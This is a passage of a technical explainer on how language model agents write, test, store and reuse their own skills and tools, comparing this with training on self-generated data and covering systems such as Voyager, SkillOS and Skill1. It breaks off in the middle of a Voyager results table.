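# How language model agents make their own skills and tools while they work

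## What does it mean for an agent to make its own skill or tool?

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it has finished a task. Most agents use only the tools that programmers supplied in advance. Some also write new tools or procedures during a task, use them at once, and in certain systems keep them for the next task. The idea dates from about 2023, but most of the work on it is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers on collections of agent skills that change over time, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

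### The model and the software around it

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the numbers that training sets and ordinary use doesn't change. The context window is the maximum number of tokens in one call to the model, counting both input and output, so it limits how long the text can be. If an agent works out something useful on Monday, it can use it on Tuesday only if the software puts it back into the text or leaves it somewhere the agent can look.

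Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the call, adds the output to the text, and sends the text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and each one lengthens the text, so the software eventually has to replace the history with a shorter version.

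Engineers call this software the harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists its functions as running tools, managing the context, enforcing safety rules and saving state between steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, while *SIA* (2026) uses both words for everything in an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. Self-made tools are hard to classify under that last definition, because a script the agent writes is model output, but once the agent can call it, it does the same job as a tool that came with the harness.

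A shell makes this easy because it lets an agent run any command on the computer. The agent can write a program to a file in one step and run it in the next, without anyone changing the harness. Because an agent with a shell can run any command, developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can run without reaching the rest of the system. The degree of isolation varies a lot. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation for its Claude models, skills that run through the company's programming interface have no network access, while skills in Claude Code, which runs on the user's own machine, have the same access as any other program there.

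Coding agents write code as their ordinary work, so an agent must do more than write code to count as making a tool. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent produces for its user, such as a repaired program, from the agent itself, which it divides into assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture and weights. Repairing a faulty patch changes only the product. Making a tool changes the agent's assets, because the agent will use the tool in its own further work. It doesn't change the weights, as training a model on examples it wrote itself would.

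### Four parts of a skill

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). Write O for what the agent can observe, G for its possible goals, H for the history of the task so far, A for the basic actions open to it and Σ for its stock of skills. Then:

- C: O × G → {0, 1} is the applicability condition. It takes the current observation and goal and answers whether the skill fits. Without it, the procedure cannot select itself, and something else has to know when to use it.
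- π: O × H → A ∪ Σ is the policy, the procedure proper. At each step it gives the next action or calls another skill. Without it there is only a label, with nothing to run.
- T: O × H × G → {0, 1} is the termination condition, which settles whether the skill has finished, successfully or not. Without it a caller can't tell when to take over again, so skills can't be chained.
- R = (name, parameters, return values) is the interface. Without it the agent may have the knowledge, but no program or other skill can call it.

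Three of the four parts come from the options framework, introduced in 1999 in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards). An option has a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping condition. Jiang and colleagues add R because language model agents need something they can call by name, whereas in the options framework a higher-level policy picks options implicitly. They also acknowledge that a yes-or-no C is a simplification. Real systems often compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold, and sometimes C and T are part of the surrounding software rather than the skill.

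Other researchers divide a skill into different parts. A skill in *Skill-Pro* (2026) has an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition, all in plain language, and no separate interface. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an instruction document, supporting resources and applicability conditions, which leaves the stopping rule inside the instructions. Li keeps all four parts and adds three for skills that change over time: a way to edit the skill, a way to check it, and a record of which version replaced which. All of these definitions include a procedure and a condition for using it, but not all of them list the stopping rule as a separate part.

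The definition also distinguishes skills from tools, plans and stored memories. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions of its own, such as a web search or a function that writes a file. It has an R and something to run, but no C. As Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out, a search tool doesn't specify when searching is better than relying on memory. A plan breaks one task into sub-goals and usually disappears with the session, whereas a skill persists. A skill also differs from a stored memory in recording how to act rather than what happened. OpenAI's developer guide, *Skills*, makes a practical distinction between tools and skills, with a server supplying live data and actions and the skill covering when to call them, in what order, and how to handle incomplete results.

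Li is less convinced that form separates a tool from a skill. For Li, the same Python function can be a tool in one system and a skill in another. It is a skill if the agent proposed it, revised it from experience, checked it before storing it, and continues to maintain it. If an agent writes a bare function with no stated conditions for its use, tests it and stores it, Jiang and colleagues would call it a tool because of its structure, while Li would call it a skill because of its history. It is probably simplest to use "tool" for the callable script and "skill" for the procedure with its conditions, and to state separately who wrote it.

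Even then, papers use "skill" for physically very different things. Li counts six:

- programs, as in Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft
- short written lessons
- packages of instructions and files
- adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weights
- records of past runs
- bare labels for what an agent can supposedly do

The word "skill" can refer to a program, a written lesson, a trained adapter or a workflow graph, which sets out steps and the links between them. Anyone can run a program against a test. A written lesson moves easily from one model to another, but the only way to check it is to see whether later tasks go better. An adapter works only with a compatible model, no one can read it, and changing it requires more training. Because of these differences, a result about one kind of skill is fairly weak evidence about the others.

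### The skill package

Anthropic and OpenAI package skills in the same format, a folder. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a single file, SKILL.md, which contains a few lines of metadata followed by instructions in formatted text. The only required metadata fields are a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

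An agent doesn't read all of this at the start. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files:

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's text, at a cost of about 100 tokens each.
2. A user asks for the text of a PDF. The request matches the description, so the agent uses a shell command to read SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens.
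3. SKILL.md mentions a second file about filling in forms. This task has no forms, so the agent never opens it.

Scripts use even fewer tokens, because the agent runs them and only their output enters the context. With 200 skills installed, the descriptions take up around 20,000 tokens, while the full instructions could take up a million.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives two reasons for bundling code with a skill. Running a sorting program takes far less computation than generating a sorted list token by token, and the program behaves the same way every time. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, its manual for Codex users, instead recommends preferring instructions and adding scripts only for work that needs predictable behaviour or outside software.

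This makes a skill's description very important. Codex limits its initial list of skills to about 2% of the context window. When there are too many skills to fit, it first shortens their descriptions, and if there are very many, it may leave some off the list. The agent won't use a skill missing from that list unless the user asks for it by name.

The format only partly covers the four-part definition. The description serves as C, and the instructions and scripts make up π. The name supplies a little of R, but the format doesn't require fields for parameters or return values. T has no field, and the specification sets no format for the instructions, so a skill has a stopping rule only if its writer includes one. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, liked how small the specification is but found it "quite heavily under-specified".

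Some researchers have tried to restore the structure. Zep, the system in *Learning by Doing* (2026), stores each skill as a contract with separate fields for when to use it, when not to use it, completion criteria, stop conditions and known failures. It then generates the SKILL.md from the contract. A program can check or edit one field without changing the others. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (2026) proposes a shared structured record alongside the document, because otherwise every registry and reviewer has to extract the same facts from the prose.

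Anthropic first presented the format as a way for people to hand their expertise to an agent, like an onboarding guide for a new colleague. It also hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. The format allows this, since any agent that can write files can write a SKILL.md.

### An invented example: the supplier's spreadsheet

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to load suppliers' price lists into a database. One supplier, Norvik, sends a spreadsheet in which each product takes up three rows, prices use a comma as the decimal point, and the last row gives the total number of products. The agent's standard spreadsheet reader returns about three times as many products as Norvik listed, most of them without a price.

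The agent prints the first forty rows, works out the pattern, and writes a script that joins each group of three rows into one record. On the first test the script finds 412 products, but the last row of the sheet gives the total as 418. The script missed six products whose rows are split by a page break and a repeated header. The agent changes the script to skip those headers and runs it again. This time it gets 418, and the agent uses the tool it has made to load the prices.

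Then it saves the work. It creates a folder, puts the script in it, and writes a SKILL.md with a name, a description and instructions. The four parts come from different steps:

| Part | In the saved skill | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C | Use for Norvik price lists with three rows per product; do not use for Norvik invoices | Writing the description |
| π | The instructions and the corrected script | Writing the parser, then fixing it after the first test |
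| T | Finish when the number of records equals the total in the last row; after two failed attempts, stop and report | Testing |
| R | Name: norvik-price-list. Input: a spreadsheet file. Output: a table of product codes, names and prices | Using the script, then saving it under a name |

During the task the agent did not need to write down C, because it already had the file it needed to parse. When it saves the parser, it has to decide when else the parser applies, and it has the least evidence for this part. It has run π on a real file with a total to check against, but C is a guess about files it has never seen, and Norvik might switch to four rows next quarter. The test of π is also incomplete, because a script could find all 418 products and still misread a price.

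### Tools that agents discard and tools that they keep

If the agent had stopped after loading the prices, the parser would have been a throwaway tool. Live-SWE-agent, a software-repair agent, is designed to make tools like this. It starts with little more than a shell, and its instructions let it make tools for any purpose without requiring them to be general (Xia, Wang and colleagues, *Live-SWE-agent*, 2025). In one task, it wrote a script to display MARC files, a format for library catalogue records, in readable form so that it could see what the test cases contained. The script is roughly a real-life version of the Norvik parser, and it would be little help with a bug in, say, a web server.

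Voyager keeps its programs and builds on them in later tasks. This requires a library, which Li defines as a collection of skills and a way to find or combine them. A library requires work that a throwaway tool doesn't, such as writing descriptions, checking new skills before adding them, searching existing skills, and repairing outdated ones.

A tool that the agent discards after one task is worth writing only if it saves at least as much effort in that task as it took to write. A tool that the agent keeps can save less than that at first and still be worth writing, provided the agent uses it again. However, a mistake in a kept tool can recur every time the agent retrieves it, while a mistake in a throwaway tool usually spoils only one task.

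Zhou, Hu and colleagues count reuse, whether within a task or across tasks, as a way for an agent to improve itself. The agent has to use the saved item in later work, and that work has to go better than it did before the change; storage alone is not enough. By that standard, the Norvik parser has helped once, within the task that produced it, and the saved skill has not helped yet.

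## How does this differ from training a model on data it wrote itself?

The agent in the Norvik example finished with a new folder on disk and unchanged weights. A developer could instead have a model write thousands of practice examples and then train it further on them, which is called fine-tuning. That would change the weights and leave no file for the agent to consult. Both methods loosely count as a model teaching itself, and surveys sometimes group them together, but they fail in different ways and suit different problems.

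### Self-Instruct

In 2022 a plain language model could continue a text but was bad at following an instruction. The usual remedy was to fine-tune it on instructions and answers that people had written, which was slow and expensive. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 write nearly all of them:

1. **Seed tasks.** The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
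2. **New instructions.** A program shows GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continues the list.
3. **Sorting.** GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task (one with a short list of possible answers) or not.
4. **Answers.** For most tasks GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and then writes an input to fit. In the usual order it favoured one answer: for a task about detecting grammar errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
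5. **Filtering.** The program drops any new instruction that is too similar to an existing one, with a cut-off of 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. It also drops instructions about images or graphs, examples that give one input two different outputs, and outputs that just repeat the input. The surviving tasks join the pool for the next round.
6. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the same GPT-3 on the whole collection, going through it twice.

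This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Writing them cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8. These results are now dated because current models already come with instruction training.

Step 5 doesn't check whether answers are right. One of the researchers reviewed 200 examples and found that 92% had a sensible instruction, but only 58% had an acceptable output and only 54% were valid in every part. GPT-3 still improved. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct, so the training probably taught GPT-3 what an answer to an instruction looks like more than it taught any facts. Human ratings of the model nearly stopped rising after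 about 16,000 instructions, but replacing the outputs with a stronger model's improved the results by another 10%.

According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the later Alpaca project used the Self-Instruct procedure to generate questions but took its answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca therefore learned from another model's data rather than its own.

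### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to use existing tools, not to create new ones. The model, GPT-J, has 6.7 billion parameters and learned to call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system.

GPT-J first goes through ordinary web text and inserts calls where they might help. Suppose a sentence reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. GPT-J might insert a calculator call just before "29%". A program runs the call, gets 0.29, and measures whether this makes the following words easier to predict. It keeps the call only if

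L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the errors with no call at all and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The researchers then fine-tune GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer's training raised GPT-J's score from 7.5% to 40.4%, while GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Toolformer's filter is much stricter than Self-Instruct's because it measures whether each call helped. It's also wasteful, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. Toolformer can't feed one tool's output into another because its training text contains no such chains, and adding a sixth tool would require new demonstrations and another round of training.

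### Weights and files compared

| | Training on self-written data | Making skills at run time |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | Files outside the model |
| When | In a separate training run, usually before deployment | During a task or just after it |
| What triggers it | A developer decides to train | The agent meets a gap or a failure, or reviews a finished task |
| What checks it | Filters on the examples, then tests of the whole model | A run on the task at hand, and sometimes tests before saving |
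| Can a person read it? | The examples, yes; the changed weights, no | Yes |
| Can a person undo it? | Only by restoring the old weights or training again | Yes, by editing or deleting the file |
| Does it move to another model? | The weights don't; the examples do, with new training | The file does, but it may help the new model less |
| Cost per use | No extra text to read | Searching for the skill and reading it, every time |
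| When it is wrong | The fault can surface anywhere and is hard to trace | The fault recurs whenever the agent uses the skill, and someone can find it |

In their survey of agent skills, Zhou and colleagues distinguish passive knowledge, which training stores in the model, from active knowledge, which an agent obtains while running. Passive knowledge is always present, but it is fixed and hard to inspect. Active knowledge is more up to date, but the agent has to find it and decide to use it.

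Training on self-written data also tolerates far more errors than a skill library does. Self-Instruct worked even though nearly half its examples were faulty, because training blends tens of thousands of them and no single one matters much. An agent that loads a skill follows that one skill, so a library in which 46% of the entries contained a mistake would probably do real harm.

Files are easier to move between models, and some evidence suggests that the benefit moves with them. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) copied skills that their agent had written, unchanged, into a different agent, Hermes. Hermes scored 51.90% on 75 practical tasks with these skills, compared with 48.02% with skills written by people. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, GPT-5.5, so the test changed the harness but not the model.

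### What counts as a skill generator?

A skill generator, which Jiang and colleagues call a meta-skill, is a skill for creating, changing or combining other skills. They treat Self-Instruct and CREATOR, a tool-writing system from 2023, only as precursors because both are "mostly offline". They argue that "meta-skill" in the strict sense should cover only generators that can be called at run time. They don't apply this quite consistently, since their overview of design patterns still gives Self-Instruct as a representative example.

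The description fits Self-Instruct, which finishes writing its data before anyone uses the trained model, but not *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023). In *CREATOR*, ChatGPT writes a new tool for each test problem as the problem arrives, and its weights don't change. Only a fixed set of demonstrations, which ChatGPT drafted and the researchers corrected, is prepared beforehand. These demonstrations are part of the prompt, and if a prepared prompt made a system offline, hardly any agent would count as running online.

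A better reason to leave CREATOR out is that its software runs the tool-writing stage on every problem, so the model never decides that it needs a tool. The system generates tools at run time, but the agent has no generator to call. CREATOR also normally discards each tool once its problem is finished. One experiment tested reuse on 100 sets of three questions that shared a method but differed in setting. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3% when it could reuse a tool from another question in the set. However, the researchers passed on only tools that had proved correct, which a working agent can't always do.

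MUSE-Autoskill meets the strict definition. When nothing in its library fits the task, the agent can call a built-in skill named skill_create, specifying the purpose, inputs and expected outputs, and get back a skill package that it can use in the same task. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the agent chooses when to create a skill.

Some systems fit neither column of the table. In LATM, another 2023 system, a strong model writes a tool from a few sample problems, and a cheaper model then calls it. Some coding agents rewrite their own software in a separate improvement phase before anyone gives them real work. Both approaches produce code that a person can read, test and delete, as with a skill made at run time. But an agent whose tools were all finished before deployment cannot respond when Norvik changes its spreadsheet.

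### Training a model to write better skills

Reinforcement learning combines the two methods more thoroughly. The skills stay in files, but training changes the weights of the model that writes them. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. An executor does the tasks, and a curator maintains the skill library. Only the curator is trained. Each skill is a single file in the SKILL.md format.

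For each task, a keyword search finds relevant skills and the executor attempts the task with them. The curator then reads the record of the attempt, a verdict on whether it succeeded, and the related skills. It can insert, update or delete skills. The verdict comes from the executor's own model, so the curator may learn from a failed attempt that the model wrongly judged a success.

A skill shows its worth only later, which makes it hard to reward. SkillOS therefore trains on groups of related tasks, starting each group with an empty library. The reward for the curator's work on a group is

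r = r_task + 1.0 · r_calls + 0.1 · r_content + 0.05 · r_length

- r_task is the executor's success rate on every task in the group except the first, which it attempts before any skills exist.
- r_calls is the share of the curator's edits that were valid commands.
- r_content is a score that another model, Qwen3-32B, gives to the skills.
- r_length is higher when the library is short compared with the text the curator read, which discourages copying whole records into it.

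The curator works through each group eight times, building a different library each time. Training then makes the choices from the above-average attempts more likely. This took about three days on 16 H100 graphics processors for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away.

These are the success rates on 140 ALFWorld test tasks, averaged over three runs:

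| Who writes the skills | Executor: Qwen3-8B | Executor: Qwen3-32B | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.9% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 50.7% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as curator | 61.2% | 68.6% | 80.2% |

In the first column, writing skills without training adds about 5 points, and training the curator that writes them adds another 8. The best earlier method, ReasoningBank, reached 55.7% with the same executor. The trained curator's lead over ReasoningBank is somewhat uncertain, because its results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across three runs. On mathematics and science questions, the gains were smaller, from 69.6% to 73.8% with Qwen3-8B, and the untrained curator did not help (68.9%).

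The most useful part of the design seems to be the grouping. When the researchers trained on random sequences of tasks instead, success fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. It fell to 58.6% without the content score and 60.0% without the length reward. The curator's habits changed as well. Early in training it mostly inserted new skills and padded them with general tips. Later it spent more of its edits on revising old skills, and it added instructions for what to do when a step fails. (Ouyang and colleagues also use "meta-skills" for general strategies such as checking one's work, which are not skill generators.)

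The curator had trained only with Qwen3-8B as its executor, yet it also helped the two stronger ones. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that a curator can serve different executors. *EASE* (2026) disputes how far that goes, arguing that good curation depends on how the particular executor behaves. It trains a curator with several executors and gives it a running profile of the current one. The SkillOS table gives *EASE*'s argument some support, since Gemini's skills added 13 points when Gemini used them but only 3 when Qwen3-8B did. A skill that suits a strong model may therefore be little use to a weak one.

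Two other systems train a single model to do the tasks and write the skills. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives every reward from whether the task succeeded. For each skill, the system keeps a running average of the results of tasks for which a search returned it. When the model writes a new skill, its reward is the result of the current task minus the highest average among the skills the search returned. Success therefore earns a large reward when the existing skills have done badly and almost none when they have done well. The system adds the new skill to its library only if the task succeeded.

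*SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests each edit more directly. After every training task, the model must propose a skill, update one, or leave the library alone. The system then runs four related tasks with and without the edit, and saves the edit only if it helps on balance. During evaluation, it drops this test and saves every valid edit. In effect, the model's trained judgment replaces the test, which takes less compute but leaves nothing to catch a bad edit. SkillMaster reached 98.7% on ALFWorld, but it started with a library from an earlier project, and its initial training used examples written by another model, Claude.

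Lin and colleagues object that reinforcement learning ties skills to the model that trained with them, so another agent can't use them directly. That seems too strong for SkillOS, whose skills are plain text and helped two executors that weren't used in training. But Ouyang and colleagues changed only the model behind the executor and never moved the skills into a different agent.

### Moving skills into weights

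An agent's experience at run time can also be used for training. Jiang and colleagues give two examples: AgentTuning, which fine-tunes smaller models on records of GPT-4 doing tasks, and FireAct, which fine-tunes agents on records that alternate reasoning with actions. They regard this training as changing how the skill is represented, comparable to turning a long record into a short function.

Training a model to use tools can also unintentionally improve its performance without them. With its tools switched off, Toolformer still scored 14.8% on ASDiv, a set of math word problems. That was about twice the score of GPT-J, the model it was built from. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many calculator results had improved the model's own arithmetic.

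A skill trained into the weights no longer takes up room in the context window, and the agent no longer has to look it up. But nobody can read it, test it separately or delete it. Training therefore suits procedures that the agent needs on nearly every task and that rarely change. The Norvik parser is a bad candidate because the layout may change. If Norvik switches to four rows per product, someone can correct the saved script in a minute, whereas a retrained model would need more training to replace the old layout.

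### Which works better?

The best argument for training is that run-time skills depend on it, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can use anything outside its weights. Before Self-Instruct training, GPT-3 mostly answered instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text, so a SKILL.md file would have been of little use to it. Toolformer's method likewise did little for models below about 775 million parameters.

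Skills written at run time work better than training when the knowledge is local, recent or scarce. An agent can write and test a parser using one Norvik spreadsheet, but a single example is far too little to train on. Many companies also use models whose weights they can't access, so skill files are their only option.

A clean comparison would give the same model the same experience and store it in the weights in one case and in files in the other. None of these experiments does that. The closest is in *Skill1*, which lists results on ALFWorld for many methods, all using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

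| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training, no stored experience | 14.8% |
| No training, written lessons from past tasks (ExpeL) | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no library (four methods) | 75.5% to 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning plus a general memory system (Mem0) | 54.7% |
| Skill1 trained without its library | 80.9% |
| Skill1 | 97.5% |

Training improves performance far more here than stored lessons do, and a good library improves it further. The library's gain is 16.6 points over Skill1 trained without a library, but only 6.7 over the best method that never had one. A poor store of experience can also hurt performance. The agent with Mem0 did much worse than an agent given the same kind of training without it, which reached 77.6%.

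These results favour training somewhat. Shi and colleagues copied most of the baseline results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. The trained models were also trained at length on the same six types of chore that appear in the test, which is about as favourable to training as a benchmark gets. In addition, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak at writing and using skills.

Training the curator made less difference with a stronger model. In the SkillOS results, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 66.4% to 79.3% using skills it had written itself, with no change to any weights. With the curator trained for three days, it reached 80.2%, but the 0.9-point difference between the two is well within the variation between runs.

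## Which steps of finding and writing skills can the agent take over?

Without an agent that writes skills, an employee at the company in the Norvik example would have to notice that Norvik's price lists fail every month, write a procedure for reading them, test it on an old file, save it where colleagues can find it, and correct it when the layout changes. Creating, testing and maintaining each skill takes work, and Li points out that people do most of it before they know which skills anyone will need.

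Agents can now do at least part of each of these steps. In most systems, though, people still choose the tasks or decide what counts as success.

### The life cycle of a skill

Jiang and colleagues divide the life of a skill into seven stages:

1. **Discovery:** identifying a recurring task, failure or bottleneck that justifies a skill.
2. **Practice:** trying a candidate procedure repeatedly and improving it.
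3. **Distillation:** turning the record of those attempts into a compact procedure with its conditions and interface.
4. **Storage:** saving the skill with an index entry and a version.
5. **Retrieval and composition:** finding the right skills for a task and combining them.
6. **Execution:** running the skill within limits on what it can touch.
7. **Evaluation and update:** watching how the skill performs, then revising, replacing or retiring it.

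Practice makes a procedure more reliable, as when the agent fixed its Norvik parser after the first test. Writing the SKILL.md was distillation, which changes the procedure's form.

Later stages can also lead back to earlier ones. A skill that performs badly goes back to practice. A search that misses a relevant skill is a reason to fix the index. A failure at run time can show that the agent needs a skill nobody has written, which starts discovery again.

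Research has covered the stages unevenly. Of the 19 systems Jiang and colleagues rate, 17 make execution a primary focus. Only seven do so for discovery, and eight don't address it at all. Only CRADLE, a game-playing agent, makes all seven stages a primary focus. The literature search mostly ended in February 2025, so these counts describe older systems.

### Noticing a gap and filling it

Discovery shows that a procedure is missing, and a skill generator writes one. A person can do either step. The employee could notice the Norvik problem and ask the agent for a parser, or the agent could report the failures and leave the employee to write the parser. A system can therefore write tools without noticing that a procedure is missing, as CREATOR does.

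Jiang and colleagues don't fully separate finding a gap from writing a skill to fill it. They also write that a generator "automates what would otherwise be manual discovery", and their example generator does both, searching the agent's task history for recurring patterns before it writes and tests candidates. The distinction is still useful because the two steps fail differently. An agent that misses a gap keeps solving the same problem from scratch, whereas the errors from a faulty skill compound when later skills build on it.

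"Discovery" has a narrower meaning for Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*. They write it as

S_new = D(H)

where H is a collection of logs from past tasks, D is the discovery procedure and S_new is a set of candidate skills. D looks for a stretch of steps that had a lasting, predictable effect on the environment and that leaves the agent with fewer choices to weigh in future. Under this definition the agent must already have carried out the procedure at least once. A task that it has never managed gives D nothing to extract, although for Jiang and colleagues the failure itself would count as a discovery.

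Li has eight stages and none called discovery. They line up with the manual work roughly as follows:

| Work by hand | Jiang and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a recurring task or failure | Discovery | Evidence acquisition |
| Write the procedure | Practice, distillation | Proposal |
| Test it | Practice | Verification and admission |
| File it | Storage | Organisation and storage |
| Find it and use it | Retrieval and composition, execution | Retrieval and composition |
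| Revise it | Evaluation and update | Maintenance and repair |
| Pass it on | No separate stage | Distillation and portability |
| Record who changed what, and why | No separate stage | Governance and provenance |

The biggest difference is that Li makes the admission check a separate stage. Models can easily produce plausible skills, so a library improves only if something filters them. "Distillation" also has a different meaning in each scheme. In the eight-stage scheme, it means moving a procedure between files, model weights, agents or users. That scheme has no execution stage because running a skill matters mainly as a source of new evidence.

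### What prompts an agent to write a skill?

The most direct signal that the agent needs a new skill is a failed search of the library, when no stored skill fits the task. MUSE-Autoskill can call its generator at this point. The agent can notice the gap without knowing whether it succeeded at the task, but a user has already chosen that task. The search can also miss a skill that is badly described, and the agent may then write a duplicate.

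Repetition is another sign that a procedure is worth saving as a skill. Jiang and colleagues describe DEPS, a Minecraft agent that splits goals into sub-goals and turns the ones that keep recurring into skills. AppAgent, which operates phone apps, instead looks for reusable patterns in users' demonstrations. Repetition is good evidence that a skill would get used but poor evidence that the procedure is right, because an agent can keep repeating an inefficient one. AppAgent partly avoids this problem by having people supply the examples.

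An agent can also start from a failed attempt if a test written by a person, a reward, or another model's verdict defines what counts as failure. Badhe and colleagues distinguish three uses of a failure. Some systems use it to make a repair, some compare it with a success, and some only use it to reject a candidate. None of these uses shows whether the skill was at fault. EmbodiSkill, a system in Li's survey, tries to distinguish a defect in the skill from a mistake in following it, because otherwise the agent may rewrite good instructions.

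With a self-set curriculum, the agent chooses a sequence of practice tasks and writes skills as it completes them, so it can build a library before any user needs it. People still set the overall goal and the limits on what the agent may try.

The last signal is a prompt to reflect, which the harness sends at a set point to have the model consider whether it has learned anything worth saving. SkillMaster does this after every training task. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the model analyse a failed attempt in writing before trying again, but doesn't save the analysis as a permanent skill. People decide when the prompt is sent, and the quality of the answer is limited by how well the model judges its own work.

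The coding sheet in the survey by Li gives some idea of how common these signals are. Outside its sections on infrastructure and safety, it lists 65 methods:

| What starts an update | Methods |
|---|---|
| The end of a task | 24 |
| A failure | 15 |
| A step in reinforcement learning | 11 |
| A regular schedule | 10 |
| An edit by a user or author | 5 |

More than half of the methods update at the end of a task or on a schedule, rather than when the agent notices a gap. This timing determines when the agent looks for a skill to write, but the model still has to judge whether there is one. The categories are coarse and don't include failed searches or prompts to reflect. For instance, MUSE-Autoskill appears under "end of a task", although a failed search can also trigger its generator.

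### Voyager, step by step

Voyager is the standard example of an agent that handles nearly the whole cycle. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it to play Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make better and better tools, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the difficult work and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for smaller jobs, and no weights changed. One cycle runs like this:

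1. **Choosing a task.** GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, surroundings, health, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposes one short task that is new but not too hard, such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe".
2. **Retrieving skills.** GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for the task. The software turns this, together with feedback from the game, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then fetches the five stored skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
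3. **Writing code.** GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function that can call the retrieved skills and a set of basic actions, such as mining a block or crafting an item.
4. **Running it.** The game reports problems, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks. The code interpreter reports errors. When GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.
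5. **Self-verification.** A second GPT-4 call reads the task and the agent's new state, decides whether the task succeeded, and if not, suggests what to change.
6. **Trying again.** GPT-4 gets up to four rounds. After that the task goes on the failed list, and the agent may return to it later.
7. **Storage.** If the task succeeded, GPT-3.5 describes the function in at most six sentences, and the software files the function under the embedding of that description.

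New skills can call old ones. For example, a stored function for catching fish first checks for a fishing rod and, if there isn't one, calls another skill to make it. In 309 retrieval tests, the right skill was among the five results 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

Before Voyager ran, Wang and colleagues wrote its overall goal (to discover as many diverse things as possible), programmed eight of the basic actions, and prohibited tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading. Voyager received only text, so it couldn't see whether, for example, a hole had the right shape. To get it to build a house, people took over part of the cycle, either criticising the result or splitting the job into smaller steps.

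Self-verification is also weaker than some later descriptions suggest. In Voyager, GPT-4 judged whether a task had succeeded from the game state after a single run. The surveys by Li and by Badhe and colleagues both list this check as a unit test, which is a small program that tests one piece of code. GPT-4 could infer from rotten flesh in the agent's inventory that the agent had killed a zombie, but it sometimes failed to infer from spider string that the agent had killed a spider.

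A single run can also leave bugs undetected. One skill that Wang and colleagues published, craftWoodenPlanks, mines a log if the inventory contains none, but it doesn't check afterwards which kind of wood it has, so the next step has no valid item to craft. The function works whenever the agent already has a log, which is probably how it got into the library.

### What the Voyager experiments found

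Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general agent methods that they adapted to Minecraft, each with 160 rounds of prompting. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods. Two of the three, ReAct and Reflexion, never made even a wooden tool. The table gives the average number of rounds that the others needed to reach each level, over three runs:

| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
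|---|---|---|---|---|
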